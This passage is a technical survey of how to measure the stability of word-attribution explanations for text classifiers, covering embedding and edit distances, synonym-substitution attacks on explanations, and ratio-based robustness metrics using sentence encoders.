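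Most stability tests would then discard "bad", because replacing "good" with it changes the prediction. In this example, that leaves no replacement words to test within the ball of radius 0.5. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between embeddings instead of the distance, doesn't help either, because the angle between "good" and "bad" is about 6 degrees, while the angle between "good" and "excellent" is about 10.

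Real embeddings have this problem because models learn them from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in similar contexts. For example, people describe the weather as hot or cold and a film as good or bad. Opposites therefore often have a high cosine similarity and fall into the same cluster, which *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) calls the antonym paradox.

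Cosine similarity still barely separates synonyms from antonyms in larger language models. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) compared synonym pairs and antonym pairs in three models of increasing size: Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, cosine similarity separated the two kinds of pairs modestly at the embedding layer and not at all in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the similarities became nearly identical, with only a slight difference at Llama's final layer.

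The models still encoded the distinction, however. Diera and Scherp also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, to sort word pairs into synonyms, antonyms, two other relations and unrelated words. At the best layer of Llama, the probes correctly classified 98% of the antonyms and 74% of the synonyms. The distinction lies in certain directions of the space, so a distance that treats all directions alike mostly fails to reflect it.

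One solution is to train an embedding in which distance does follow meaning. Chen and colleagues did this with a loss function that pulls similar words together and pushes dissimilar ones apart:

$$\mathcal{L}(y,d)=(1-y)\,\alpha d+y\,\max(0,\,m-d)$$

For a similar pair, $y=0$ and the loss grows with the distance $d$. For a dissimilar pair, $y=1$ and the loss is zero once the words are at least $m$ apart, where $m$ is a margin the developer chooses. Minimizing this loss with a suitable margin would move "excellent" towards "good" in the example and push "bad" away.

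Someone first has to decide which words count as similar. Chen and colleagues placed "male" and "female" close together because they wanted a salary prediction that does not depend on gender. The resulting distance depends as much on a judgement about fairness as on facts about language. They also built new classifiers on top of the trained embedding, so their approach does not help someone auditing an existing model.

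### Inserted and deleted words

Swapping one word for another leaves the number of words unchanged, but people also edit text by adding and removing words. The attributions for the original and edited texts then have different lengths, so the subtraction in the local Lipschitz test is undefined.

Suppose the attribution for "The film was good" is $(0, 0.1, 0, 0.6)$ and the attribution for "The film was very good" is $(0, 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.6)$. The scores of the shared words are unchanged, and "very" has a score of 0.2. A program that adds a zero to the end of the shorter list and subtracts position by position compares the first "good" with "very" and the padding with the second "good", so the distance is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.6^2}\approx0.72$. If the program matches the words first and counts "very" as a change from zero, the distance is 0.2.

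Even after the words are matched, their scores may not be on the same scale. If the method divides the scores so that they add up to 1, the share of "good" falls from 86% to 67% only because the added word also takes a share. A spelling mistake can cause similar problems without adding a word, since the tokenizer may split the misspelled word into several tokens, each with its own score.

Text also complicates measuring the distance between inputs. Catellier and colleagues use the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts differ, and restrict their theorems to texts of equal length. Padding the shorter text would make the lengths equal, but an extra word at the beginning would still shift all the others and could make every position count as different.

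The Levenshtein distance avoids this by counting the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, recommends it as a foundation for Lipschitz conditions on language models, because the usual Lipschitz condition does not directly apply to text. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a Lipschitz guarantee does not require a distance between lists of numbers. The distance can therefore be a number of edits.

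Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, use this idea to certify the predictions of convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. Let $g(S)$ be the margin by which the predicted class beats a rival class on text $S$. They calculate a constant $G$ such that

$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\cdot d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(S,S')$$

for every other text $S'$, whatever its length. The prediction is then safe against the rival for up to $g(S)/G$ edits, rounded down. With a margin of 2.5 and $G=1$, two edits cannot reduce the margin below 0.5. On a collection of news articles, their classifier was both correct and certified against any single edit for 38.8% of the texts, and against any two edits for 13.9%.

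These results show that a Lipschitz constant can make sense for text, but they bound changes in the model's output, not in its explanations. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. For example, "good" is one edit from "food", three from "bad" and nine from "excellent".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues need a distance between vector sequences of different lengths to carry their bound through the network's layers. They use the ERP distance, which matches the items of two sequences in order. Each matched pair adds the distance between its two members to the total, and each unmatched item adds the length of its vector. One could apply this distance to attributions, and for the two sentences about the film it gives a sensible 0.2.

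The ERP distance can also miss a complete change of explanation. For example, two versions of a four-word text might have the attributions $(0, 0.6, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0.6, 0)$, so that all the importance moves from the second word to the third. Their ERP distance is zero, because leaving a zero unmatched adds nothing to the distance and the two scores of 0.6 can then be paired. A comparison of explanations therefore has to match the words as well as their scores.

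### One word can change the reasons

Even with a good distance measure and a good way of matching words, a small edit could still change which words lead the model to the same output. Consider the review "The plot was good. The cast was superb." If we insert "not" before "good", a sentiment classifier may still classify the review as positive, but only because of the praise for the cast. A faithful attribution for "good" might fall from 0.4 to −0.3. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong, even though the edit adds only one word and the prediction has not changed.

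Any model can behave differently at two neighbouring inputs, but this is much more common in text, because words like "not", "only" and "except" change the meaning of the words around them. Catellier and colleagues note that a method for turning text into numbers should reflect such changes if it is sensitive to meaning.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's 2021 experiments suggest that robustness within a small ball in the embedding has little to do with handling negation. They trained small networks to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and these got about 90% of the ordinary test sentences right. On sentences with a simple negation, built from templates, a fully connected network scored 40% and a convolutional one 38%, where guessing would give about 50%. After training to keep predictions the same throughout the ball, the fully connected network still scored only 39% to 42%, and the convolutional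 one 47% to 50%. BERT, a much larger language model with extensive pretraining, scored 79% on the same sentences without this kind of robust training.

These figures are for predictions, but a similar problem applies to explanations. An explanation method could be stable throughout the ball and still poorly explain what happens when a writer adds "not".

With text, it is harder to tell whether a change in an explanation is justified. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that the rankings of important words varied modestly when a prompt was paraphrased, and interprets this as a real change in what the model depends on, not as noise. That may be correct, but a stability score cannot confirm it.

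Potyka and colleagues go further and argue that a faithful explanation should reproduce abrupt changes in the model's behavior. They think gradients were unstable in earlier experiments because the inputs differed by discrete steps, such as a hidden word or a changed pixel, and not because of the gradient itself. They consider the gradient the best attribution available for differentiable models of continuous data.

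The discreteness of inputs accounts for unstable explanations better in text than in images. Replacing a word is a large step, so there is no reason to expect the gradient at one input to describe the model at a distant one. But the gradient of a ReLU network also jumps on continuous data, so discreteness cannot be the only cause of the unstable image maps.

### What embedding tests can still do

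A practical advantage of tests in embedding space is that they can cover far more texts than anyone could check one at a time. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable versions, there are about 95 trillion combinations. A proof that the explanation changes by at most 0.1 throughout a region containing all of them would hold for every combination, even though most of the region is not text.

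The region can be a box instead of a ball. In the invented example, the smallest box that contains "good" and "excellent" runs from 1.0 to 2.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the second. It leaves out "bad", whose second coordinate is 0.1. Several methods for certifying predictions use boxes around short lists of synonyms. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the lists have to be short because if any character can replace any other in any position, the box contains every sentence of that length. The boxes also have a fixed number of dimensions, so they cannot cover insertions or deletions.

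Chen and colleagues apply such a proof to predictions. They find the largest radius within which the prediction provably stays the same and check whether it includes the chosen replacements. For a network with 8 transformer blocks, they certified for 90% of 50 sentences that replacing gender-related words would not change the salary prediction. With 10 blocks, they could certify only 12%, although both networks were 88% accurate. The method can't establish whether the larger network was less fair or merely harder to verify. Chen and colleagues left out BERT because verifying it would have taken too much computation. They also criticise most earlier work for picking a radius without checking whether it contains any meaningful change.

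Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, try to connect word changes with changes in embedding space by measuring how each affects the model. They record how much the model's output shifts when a text is altered, then look for the smallest embedding change that shifts the output by the same amount. They raise the permitted size in steps of 0.01 and follow the model's gradient for 15 steps at each size. The first size that works becomes the score for the word change. They discarded between 8% and 25% of the altered texts, depending on the dataset and the model, because no embedding change matched closely enough.

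One of their examples shows why counting changed words is not enough. They replaced five words in each of two copies of a news item about Apple recalling batteries. In the first copy, they chose replacements to mislead BERT, which changed its classification from science and technology to business, with a probability of 81%. In the second, they chose replacements at random, such as "striker" for "cooperation", and BERT still classified the item as science and technology, with a probability of 90%. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave the two copies almost the same score.

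Across film reviews and news items, the number of changed words had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the size of the corresponding change in the embedding. Two measures of similarity in meaning had slightly stronger correlations, at 0.60 to 0.77. Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict the size of the embedding change from the text and its replacements, and it reached 0.84 to 0.95 on unseen examples.

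The link is real but depends partly on the data. When the network was trained on news and tested on film reviews, the correlation fell to 0.64, about the same as for counting the changed words. Counting did slightly better on a second measure of rank correlation.

This score would be a poor denominator for a stability test. It measures how much a change of words affects the output, but stability tests deliberately select changes that hardly affect it, so the denominator would be close to zero. Relative output stability has the same weakness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that two changes can have a similar effect on the output without being equivalent.

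### Two choices for a text criterion

A stability criterion for text has to define two things that the formula for tables already has. One is a distance between texts. This distance has to allow for added and deleted words and place "good" nearer to "excellent" than to "bad". Neither raw embeddings nor edit counts do this reliably. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) criticises an earlier text criterion for ignoring how much the alterations changed the text's meaning, which allowed unnatural replacements.

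The test also compares explanations, which for text requires a rule for matching the words of the two texts and another for words that have no counterpart. These rules depend on how people use the explanation. Someone who reads only the three highlighted words needs to know whether those three stay the same, while someone who adds up the scores for a whole sentence may not mind if importance moves from one word to its neighbour.

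## Replacing words with synonyms while the prediction holds

Replacing words with synonyms avoids several of the problems with text. Every altered copy consists of real words, it has as many words as the original, and the number of replaced words can serve as the distance. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Faithfulness Measurements for Model Interpretations*, built a stability criterion on this idea and published it the following year in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*. They look for the altered text $\tilde{x}$ that changes the ranking of the words by importance, $m(x)$, as much as possible:

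$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\;D\big(m(x),m(\tilde{x})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |s(x)-s(\tilde{x})|\le\tau,\quad \|x-\tilde{x}\|_0\le k$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the two rankings, $s(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted, and $\|x-\tilde{x}\|_0$ is the number of replaced words. Yin and colleagues allow at most four replacements and let the probability change by up to 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. A text's stability score is Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

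Trying every combination of synonyms would take too long. If each word in a 19-word sentence has ten synonyms, there are about 39 million ways to replace four words. The search is therefore greedy. It starts with the most important word, tries each synonym, keeps the one that changes the ranking most, and moves on to the next word. It stops after $k$ replacements or when the probability has moved too far. This search can miss a combination that would change the ranking more. It works for any attribution method because it needs only the finished explanations.

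### One sentence by hand

The sentence "a sometimes tedious film" comes from a related study by Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. They measured the negative-class probabilities below using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but the rankings are invented.

| Text | Probability | Ranks of "tedious", "film", "sometimes", "a" | Correlation with the original |
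|---|---|---|---|
| a sometimes tedious film | 0.98 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| a sometimes exasperating film | 0.97 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.8 |
| a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.86 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0.4 |
| a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.57 | 4, 3, 1, 2 | −0.8 |

The search starts with "tedious". Suppose it tries "boring", which leaves the ranking unchanged, and "exasperating", which swaps the first two places. It keeps "exasperating". Spearman's correlation for $n$ words is

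$$1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that word $i$ has moved. Two words have moved by one place each, so the correlation is $1-12/60=0.8$. The next word is "film". Replacing it with "flick" would lower the correlation to 0.4, but the probability would have fallen by 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 allowed for BERT. The search ends there, with a score of 0.8.

A test that only requires the label to stay the same would continue, because the model still classifies the last version as negative, and the score would be −0.8. Yin and colleagues do not seem to have enforced their limit exactly, since the probability changed by 0.12 and 0.15 in two of their printed BERT examples.

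### The results for BERT

Yin and colleagues tested sentences from film reviews (SST-2), business reviews (Yelp) and news articles (AG News), with 200 examples from each dataset and three random seeds in the 2022 version. For BERT on SST-2, average stability was 0.850 for gradient saliency, 0.604 for occlusion, 0.336 for gradient times input and −0.343 for random importance scores.

Random scores get a negative result because the search reports the lowest correlation it finds. If the method draws new random scores for every text, two rankings have an average correlation of zero. For a 19-word sentence, about the average length in SST-2, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{18}\approx0.24$, and the lowest of ten independent correlations is about −0.36 on average. A method that gave each position the same random score every time would get a correlation of 1.

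The scores also depend on how many synonyms the search can try. Longer texts or longer synonym lists give the search more chances to find a low correlation, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

Gradient times input does badly for at least two reasons. For text, gradient saliency scores each word by the length of the gradient at its embedding. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so a replaced word can get a new score even if the gradient has not changed. The products can also cancel out. For the text "A very funny movie.", every word scored almost exactly zero, and a tiny change is enough to reorder such scores. Under Spearman's correlation, that counts as a serious failure, although a user would see nothing highlighted in either version.

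### Sensitivity at the important words

Yin and colleagues proposed a second criterion, sensitivity, which tests faithfulness and is unrelated to max-sensitivity. It looks for the smallest change to the embeddings of an explanation's highest-ranked words that alters the prediction. If the explanation has found the words the model relies on, a small change should be enough.

Suppose a model's score has to fall by 0.6 for the label to change. Moving the embedding of "superb" by one unit lowers the score by 3, and moving that of "cast" by one unit lowers it by 1. Changing the label then takes a move of 0.2 units if an explanation ranks "superb" first, but 0.6 units if it ranks "cast" first. The criterion repeats this for the top 10% to 50% of the words and combines the results. Lower values are better because they mean smaller changes to the top-ranked words can change the label.

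Replacing words with synonyms is an alternative to removal tests, which delete the highest-ranked words and measure how far the model's confidence falls. Removal leaves incomplete sentences, which the model may not have learned to handle. The sensitivity criterion avoids this, but like all tests in embedding space, it produces altered embeddings that usually don't correspond to any words.

The two tests also disagree about words that count against the prediction. If a model classifies a review as positive even though it contains "hate", removing "hate" hardly lowers the model's confidence. But making the word's embedding more negative could flip the label, so "hate" counts as important under the sensitivity criterion.

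The 2021 version has a full set of results for the BiLSTM on SST-2, based on 100 examples:

| Method | Removal (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.609 | 4.367 | 0.563 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.606 | 4.500 | 0.767 |
| Occlusion | 0.595 | 4.436 | 0.756 |
| Gradient times input | 0.520 | 4.327 | 0.692 |
| VaPGD | 0.229 | 3.420 | 0.875 |
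| Gradient saliency | 0.196 | 3.448 | 0.860 |
| Random | 0.162 | 5.394 | −0.316 |

LIME is the best method on the removal test, but only random scores are less stable. Gradient saliency is barely better than random on removal but comes second on the other two tests.

VaPGD, which did best on those two tests, is Yin and colleagues' own method. It takes small steps through embedding space that lower the model's score, stays within a fixed distance of the original text, and rates each word by how far its embedding has moved. The sensitivity criterion uses the same kind of attack to find the smallest change that flips the label, so VaPGD could be expected to do well on it. Its lead in stability is less circular but small. With a BiLSTM on Yelp and AG News, there is no statistically significant difference in stability between VaPGD and gradient saliency.

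In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared three attribution methods on SST-2 and found that each came first when the test altered the text in much the same way as the method did. Leaving out one word at a time won when the test deleted words. A method that substitutes likely words won when the test substituted words. The third method, which hides the surrounding words with a padding token, won when the test padded the unimportant words.

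### Other attacks on text explanations

The attack that Sinha and colleagues released in August 2021 replaces important words with one of their 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding. The new word must be the same part of speech, the sentence's embedding must stay similar, and the label must not change. The attack may change up to half of the words, but it leaves common function words as they are.

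When Sinha and colleagues searched for the worst replacements on SST-2, changing fewer than 10% of the words lowered the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients to 0.65 for DistilBERT and 0.64 for RoBERTa, a more extensively pretrained relative of BERT. When they chose among the permitted replacements at random, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.81, so more than half of the drop from 1 occurred without the search. They also set negative correlations to zero, which raises their averages above what Yin and colleagues' method would give.

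*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes TextExplanationFooler, an attack with constraints similar to those in the 2021 attack but a different way of choosing which words to replace. It hides each word in turn to see which one affects the explanation most, then tries 15 synonyms for each word, starting with the most influential. Ivankay and colleagues tested gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and attention weights on five datasets and six model architectures, and the attack worked much better than random replacement on all of them. No architecture was clearly more stable than the others for the two gradient methods. In one news item about an American base in Romania, the correlation between the attributions before and after the attack fell to −0.07, while the model's confidence only fell from 0.99 to 0.97.

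The attack also works without access to the model. Ivankay and colleagues compiled a fixed list of the replacements their search made most often and applied it to new texts. This lowered the correlations more than random replacement did, though less than a search tailored to each text.

In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) compared synonym replacement with other small edits on 872 sentences from SST-2, using RoBERTa and Integrated Gradients. They counted an edit as a successful attack if the label stayed the same and the similarity between the attributions fell below a threshold.

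| Edit | Successful attacks | Average number of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 86.0% | 1.8 |
| Synonym | 67.1% | 1.6 |
| Different form of the same word | 39.5% | 2.0 |
| Deletion | 32.1% | 3.0 |

They report in their summary that small changes disturbed the explanations of up to 86% of the samples, but that figure is for misspellings. The misspelling attack alters the word with the highest attribution, for example by turning "astounding" into "astoumding". If the model no longer recognises the word and relies on the rest of the sentence, a faithful explanation should change. Deletion removed the words with the lowest attributions, which partly explains why it had so little effect.

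Ivankay and colleagues write that they were the first to show the problem for text classifiers, in parallel with Sinha and colleagues. Atmakuri and colleagues also call their June 2022 work the first attempt to their knowledge, but the attack by Sinha and colleagues came ten months earlier. Yin and colleagues' search for damaging synonyms also dates from 2021.

None of these studies reports how much LIME's explanations vary between repeated runs on the same text, so their results for LIME include some sampling noise. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, May 2023) measured this variation before attacking LIME with word replacements. It compared rankings using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list than Spearman's correlation does.

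These results all come from classifiers that are tiny by current standards. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) later tested three larger models, using just ten prompts per model, and found that the sets of important tokens before and after adding one token to a prompt had an overlap of only 0.44 to 0.62.

### Synonyms that change the meaning

The main objection to these tests is that many of the replacements are not synonyms in context. In Yin and colleagues' examples, "a barrel" of oil becomes "a canon", "billion" becomes "trillion", and General Motors becomes "comprehensive motors". In the news item about Romania, TextExplanationFooler replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton". The most frequent replacement in its list for AG News is "Goldman" for "Reuters". It is reasonable for an explanation to change when the text is about a different person or company.

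These replacements come from word embeddings adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. This addresses the problem that "good" lies closer to "bad" than to "excellent", but it doesn't distinguish between different senses of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". The dictionary WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend" and "urge" as a synonym for another, as in urging someone not to travel.

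Chiang and Lee took words that an attack on a news classifier had replaced and looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each in the counter-fitted embedding. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense. Another 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and 27.22 were none of these. There were no antonyms, so the counter-fitting had worked as intended.

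The figure of 0.22 probably understates how many replacements are acceptable. Chiang and Lee counted only synonyms listed in WordNet and did not ask people to judge the other replacements, some of which may be acceptable in context. The attacks also filter the candidates before using them.

The filters are weak, however. Similarity between word embeddings barely separated synonyms that matched the word's sense in context from those that didn't. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity between sentence embeddings about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even after Chiang and Lee swapped in up to ten random common words, the sentence similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more. Ivankay and colleagues report that the similarity between their original and altered texts mostly stayed above 0.7, but this is little evidence that the meaning survived.

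Poor replacements also make the text less natural. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 131 for the original SST-2 sentences to about 286 for the altered ones chosen for DistilBERT. A later criterion, in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, divides the change in the explanation by the change in meaning, so a bad synonym counts for less.

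### Same score, different reasons

A second problem is that a model can reach the same prediction in different ways, even when the synonyms are perfect. Ju and colleagues point out that a two-label classifier whose reasoning is random still has a 50% chance of giving the same label after a change.

One study tested a model whose reasons are partly visible. Its first stage selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and its second stage classifies the sentence from those words alone. The study searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection but not the label. For 31.8% of the SST-2 sentences, it found a version with 10% of the words replaced whose selection had no overlap with the original one. With 20% replaced, this rose to 50.5%. The study counted a word and its synonym as the same, so the replacements themselves did not reduce the overlap.

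No attribution method was involved, so one cannot have caused the change. An attribution that stayed the same for these sentences would have misidentified the words that reached the classifier. However, 20% of a typical SST-2 sentence is only about four words, so a complete change is easier than in a longer text. An ordinary classifier, which uses all the words at once, may also switch less abruptly.

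Ju and colleagues held only the label fixed. Yin and colleagues' limit on the probability is stricter and would exclude some of these cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's reasons stay the same. For example, a sentiment model might score a review by its strongest word of praise. In "The plot was good. The cast was superb.", "good" scores 0.90 and "superb" scores 0.89, so "good" decides the review's score. Replacing "good" with "decent", which scores 0.85, lowers the review's score by only 0.01, but "superb" now decides it.

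The limit also allows larger changes to confident predictions than it appears to. A fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.88 is within the limit for BERT, but it cuts the log-odds from 3.9 to 2.0, removing about half of the evidence for the prediction. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that either the model or the explanation method could cause a low stability score, and that finding out which would take further analysis.

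Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate instability in the model from instability in the explanation method. They added random noise to the model's output probabilities instead of its input and explained the result with LIME and two versions of SHAP. The rankings hardly changed, whereas noise in the word embeddings changed them considerably. They concluded that the model is probably the main source of instability.

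The test may have been unable to give any other result, though. If the outputs for all of LIME's masked copies receive the same random shift, only the intercept and overall scale of its linear model change, so the words keep their ranking. Adding independent noise to each copy's output would test whether the ranking is stable. But the strongest noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of a probability, and independent noise of that size would probably have changed the rankings.

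Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanations on models that are harder to mislead, since these are more likely to process similar texts in similar ways. Sinha and colleagues had already tested one such model, a BERT classifier trained on texts altered to fool it. Its explanations were less stable than those of the other two models, with a correlation of 0.53 on SST-2 when fewer than 10% of the words changed. They did not report results for the same BERT without this training, so it is unclear whether the training made the explanations more or less stable.

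## Dividing the change in the explanation by the change in meaning

A test that counts replaced words treats every one-word change as equally small. In "press the delete key", replacing "press" with "hit" or with "newspaper" counts as one change, although only "hit" preserves the meaning. Ivankay and colleagues, who had built TextExplanationFooler, address this in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (December 2022). They reuse the ratio from the local Lipschitz test but measure its two distances in ways suited to text.

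### The ratio for text

For a text $s$ and an altered version $\tilde{s}$, the score is

$$k(s)=\max_{\tilde{s}\in N(s)}\frac{d\big(A(\tilde{s}),A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{s},s)}$$

Here $A(s)$ is the attribution for $s$, and $N(s)$ contains the texts within a small distance of $s$. The predicted class must stay the same, but its probability may change by any amount. A high $k$ means an unstable explanation. Ivankay and colleagues score an explanation method on a model by averaging $k$ over a dataset.

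The distance between two attributions comes from Pearson's correlation $r$ between their scores:

$$d=1-\frac{1+r}{2}=\frac{1-r}{2}$$

The distance is 0 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0.5 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, not their ranks, so the distance barely changes if two unimportant words swap ranks while the important words keep their scores.

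For the distance between texts, Ivankay and colleagues use sentence encoders. These are networks that turn a whole text into one embedding, trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, the distance is

$$d_s=1-\frac{1+c}{2}=\frac{1-c}{2}$$

"Press the delete key" is an entire film review, which the model classifies as negative. Changing "press" to "hit" gives attributions with a correlation of −0.05 and texts with a similarity of 0.98. The ratio is $0.525/0.02$, or about 26. Changing "press" to "newspaper" gives a correlation of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.8, so the ratio is $0.2/0.2=1$. The paper prints 30 and 1.1, which it presumably calculated from unrounded values. (The printed similarities must already be on the rescaled $(1+c)/2$ scale, because otherwise the formula would give ratios twice as high.)

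In another example, two altered versions of a news item about Intel changed the attributions almost equally, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.28. A test based only on the explanations would give both versions nearly the same score. But their similarities to the original text were 0.98 and 0.91, so the ratios were 20 and 4.

Ivankay and colleagues also try a distance based on perplexity, which they calculate with the language model GPT-2:

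$$d_s=\frac{PP(\tilde{s})-PP(s)}{PP(s)+\varepsilon}$$

If a replacement raises the perplexity from 100 to 250, the distance is 1.5. This measures how much less natural the text is, but not whether it still means the same thing. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "The film was good" reverses the meaning but leaves the sentence just as natural. The distance can also be negative, because a replacement can make a clumsy sentence more natural, and a negative denominator makes the ratio meaningless.

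Ivankay and colleagues use LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to count the errors that the replacements add. They report this count separately and do not divide by it. Many good replacements add no errors, so the denominator would often be zero.

### Searching with a masked language model

To find damaging replacements, they built TransformerExplanationAttack. It first sets each word's embedding to zero in turn and measures how much the attribution changes, which shows where a replacement is likely to have the most effect. Then, starting with the most influential word, it hides one word at a time and has a masked language model, a network trained to fill in missing words, propose 15 candidates. It discards any candidate that changes the predicted class and, of the rest, keeps the one that changes the attribution most. It stops once it has replaced the permitted share of the words.

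The language model uses the surrounding words to suggest replacements, whereas TextExplanationFooler used a fixed list of synonyms. For "press", the list supplied "newspaper", which matches the wrong sense of the word, while the language model supplied "hit".

Calling the language model for every word would be slow, so the attack hides several words at once. To replace 15 words, it can hide them in groups of five and call the model three times instead of 15. With this shortcut and a small language model (DistilBERT), the attack takes about as long as TextExplanationFooler.

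However, a masked language model predicts words that fit the gap, and they may not mean the same as the hidden word. In a sports item about Pittsburgh's quarterback, Ben Roethlisberger, the attack changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", his own team. The encoder still gave the two texts a similarity of 0.97, and the ratio was 14.9.

The search also looks for the largest change in the attribution, while the definition uses the largest ratio. Suppose one replacement gives an attribution distance of 0.5 and a text distance of 0.2, and another gives 0.4 and 0.02. The search keeps the first, with a ratio of 2.5, although the second has a ratio of 20. The reported values can therefore be well below the true maximum.

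Ivankay and colleagues tested the same three explanation methods as before on six model architectures. Two of the architectures have no attention weights, which leaves 16 combinations of method and architecture for each of the five datasets of news and reviews. They varied the permitted share of replaced words from 1% to 40%, plotted $k$ against it, and compared the area under the curve for the new attack with the area for TextExplanationFooler. For most combinations, the new attack increased the area by 30% to 50% when the text distance came from a sentence encoder, and by 50% to 150% when it came from perplexity. The new attack changed the attributions more than TextExplanationFooler did, and its altered texts were at least as similar to the originals.

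These results show that the older attack underestimated the instability, at least as this ratio measures it. But the larger gain for perplexity is partly due to how the new attack chooses words. It takes them from a model trained to predict likely words, and perplexity is low when words are likely.

### Small denominators

The attribution distance cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of 30 requires a text distance below about 0.033. High ratios therefore always have small denominators, where small errors change the result most. A similarity printed as 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, so the ratio for "hit" could be from 21 to 35.

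*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) applied the same ratio to medical texts, using an encoder trained on medical language to measure the change in meaning in the denominator. In one example, a review of an antidepressant ended with "another failed med". The attack changed three words, so that the review ended with "another miracle med". The encoder's similarity for the two versions was 1.0 to the precision printed, but the cosine similarity between their attributions was 0.04.

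If a text similarity of 1.0 means at least 0.995, the text distance is at most 0.005. Rescaling the attribution similarity in the same way as Pearson's correlation gives a distance of 0.48, so the ratio is at least 96. If the text similarity were 0.9999, the ratio would be 4,800. Yet two reviews should have different explanations if one calls a drug a failure and the other calls it a miracle. The encoder did detect other changes, and the text similarity fell to 0.76 when an attack changed a patient's age from 98 to 16.

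Averaging over a dataset makes this worse. If 99 texts have a ratio of 2 and one has a ratio of 800, the average is about 10, which describes none of them. The median would still be 2.

A simple safeguard is a minimum value for the denominator, like the small constant in the relative stability measures for tables. With a minimum of 0.05, the ratio for "hit" would fall from 26 to 10.5, and the ratio for "newspaper" would stay at 1. But the analyst has to choose the minimum, and all text distances below it are then treated as equal.

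*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) recommends the Levenshtein distance for text. Dividing by it would keep the ratio from becoming extremely large, because any two different texts are at least one edit apart. But the denominator would no longer measure the change in meaning, which is what sentence encoders were introduced to do.

### What encoders miss

Small distances are also a problem because they don't reliably mean that two texts say the same thing. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, a recent sentence encoder. In a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars, changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98.

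By the formula above, the text distance is 0.02 for the harmless change and 0.01 for the negation. If both changes altered the attribution by the same amount, the ratio for the negation would be twice as large. The test would therefore penalise the explanation more for changing after the negation, even though a different explanation is more justified there.

Text embeddings often handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested general-purpose embeddings on a benchmark of negations and antonyms. The embeddings averaged 58.64% accuracy, compared with 33.33% for guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

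An encoder's similarity scores can barely reflect a change in meaning when only one word in a longer text is replaced. In *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026) took 500 excerpts, averaging 46 words, from two books and replaced one to three words in each with either synonyms or random words. For example, "good relations" became "right relations" with a synonym and "than relations" with a random word. They represented each excerpt by the average of a language model's embeddings for its tokens. With one word replaced, the cosine similarities for synonyms and for random words differed by only about 0.00006 on average, and the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely.

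These averages are cruder than the output of a trained sentence encoder, so the result may not apply to the encoders used in the 2022 ratio. Qureshi and colleagues propose an alternative that compares how far the tokens' embeddings move before and after the model processes the context. It separated synonyms from random words much better, but it requires both texts to have the same number of tokens.

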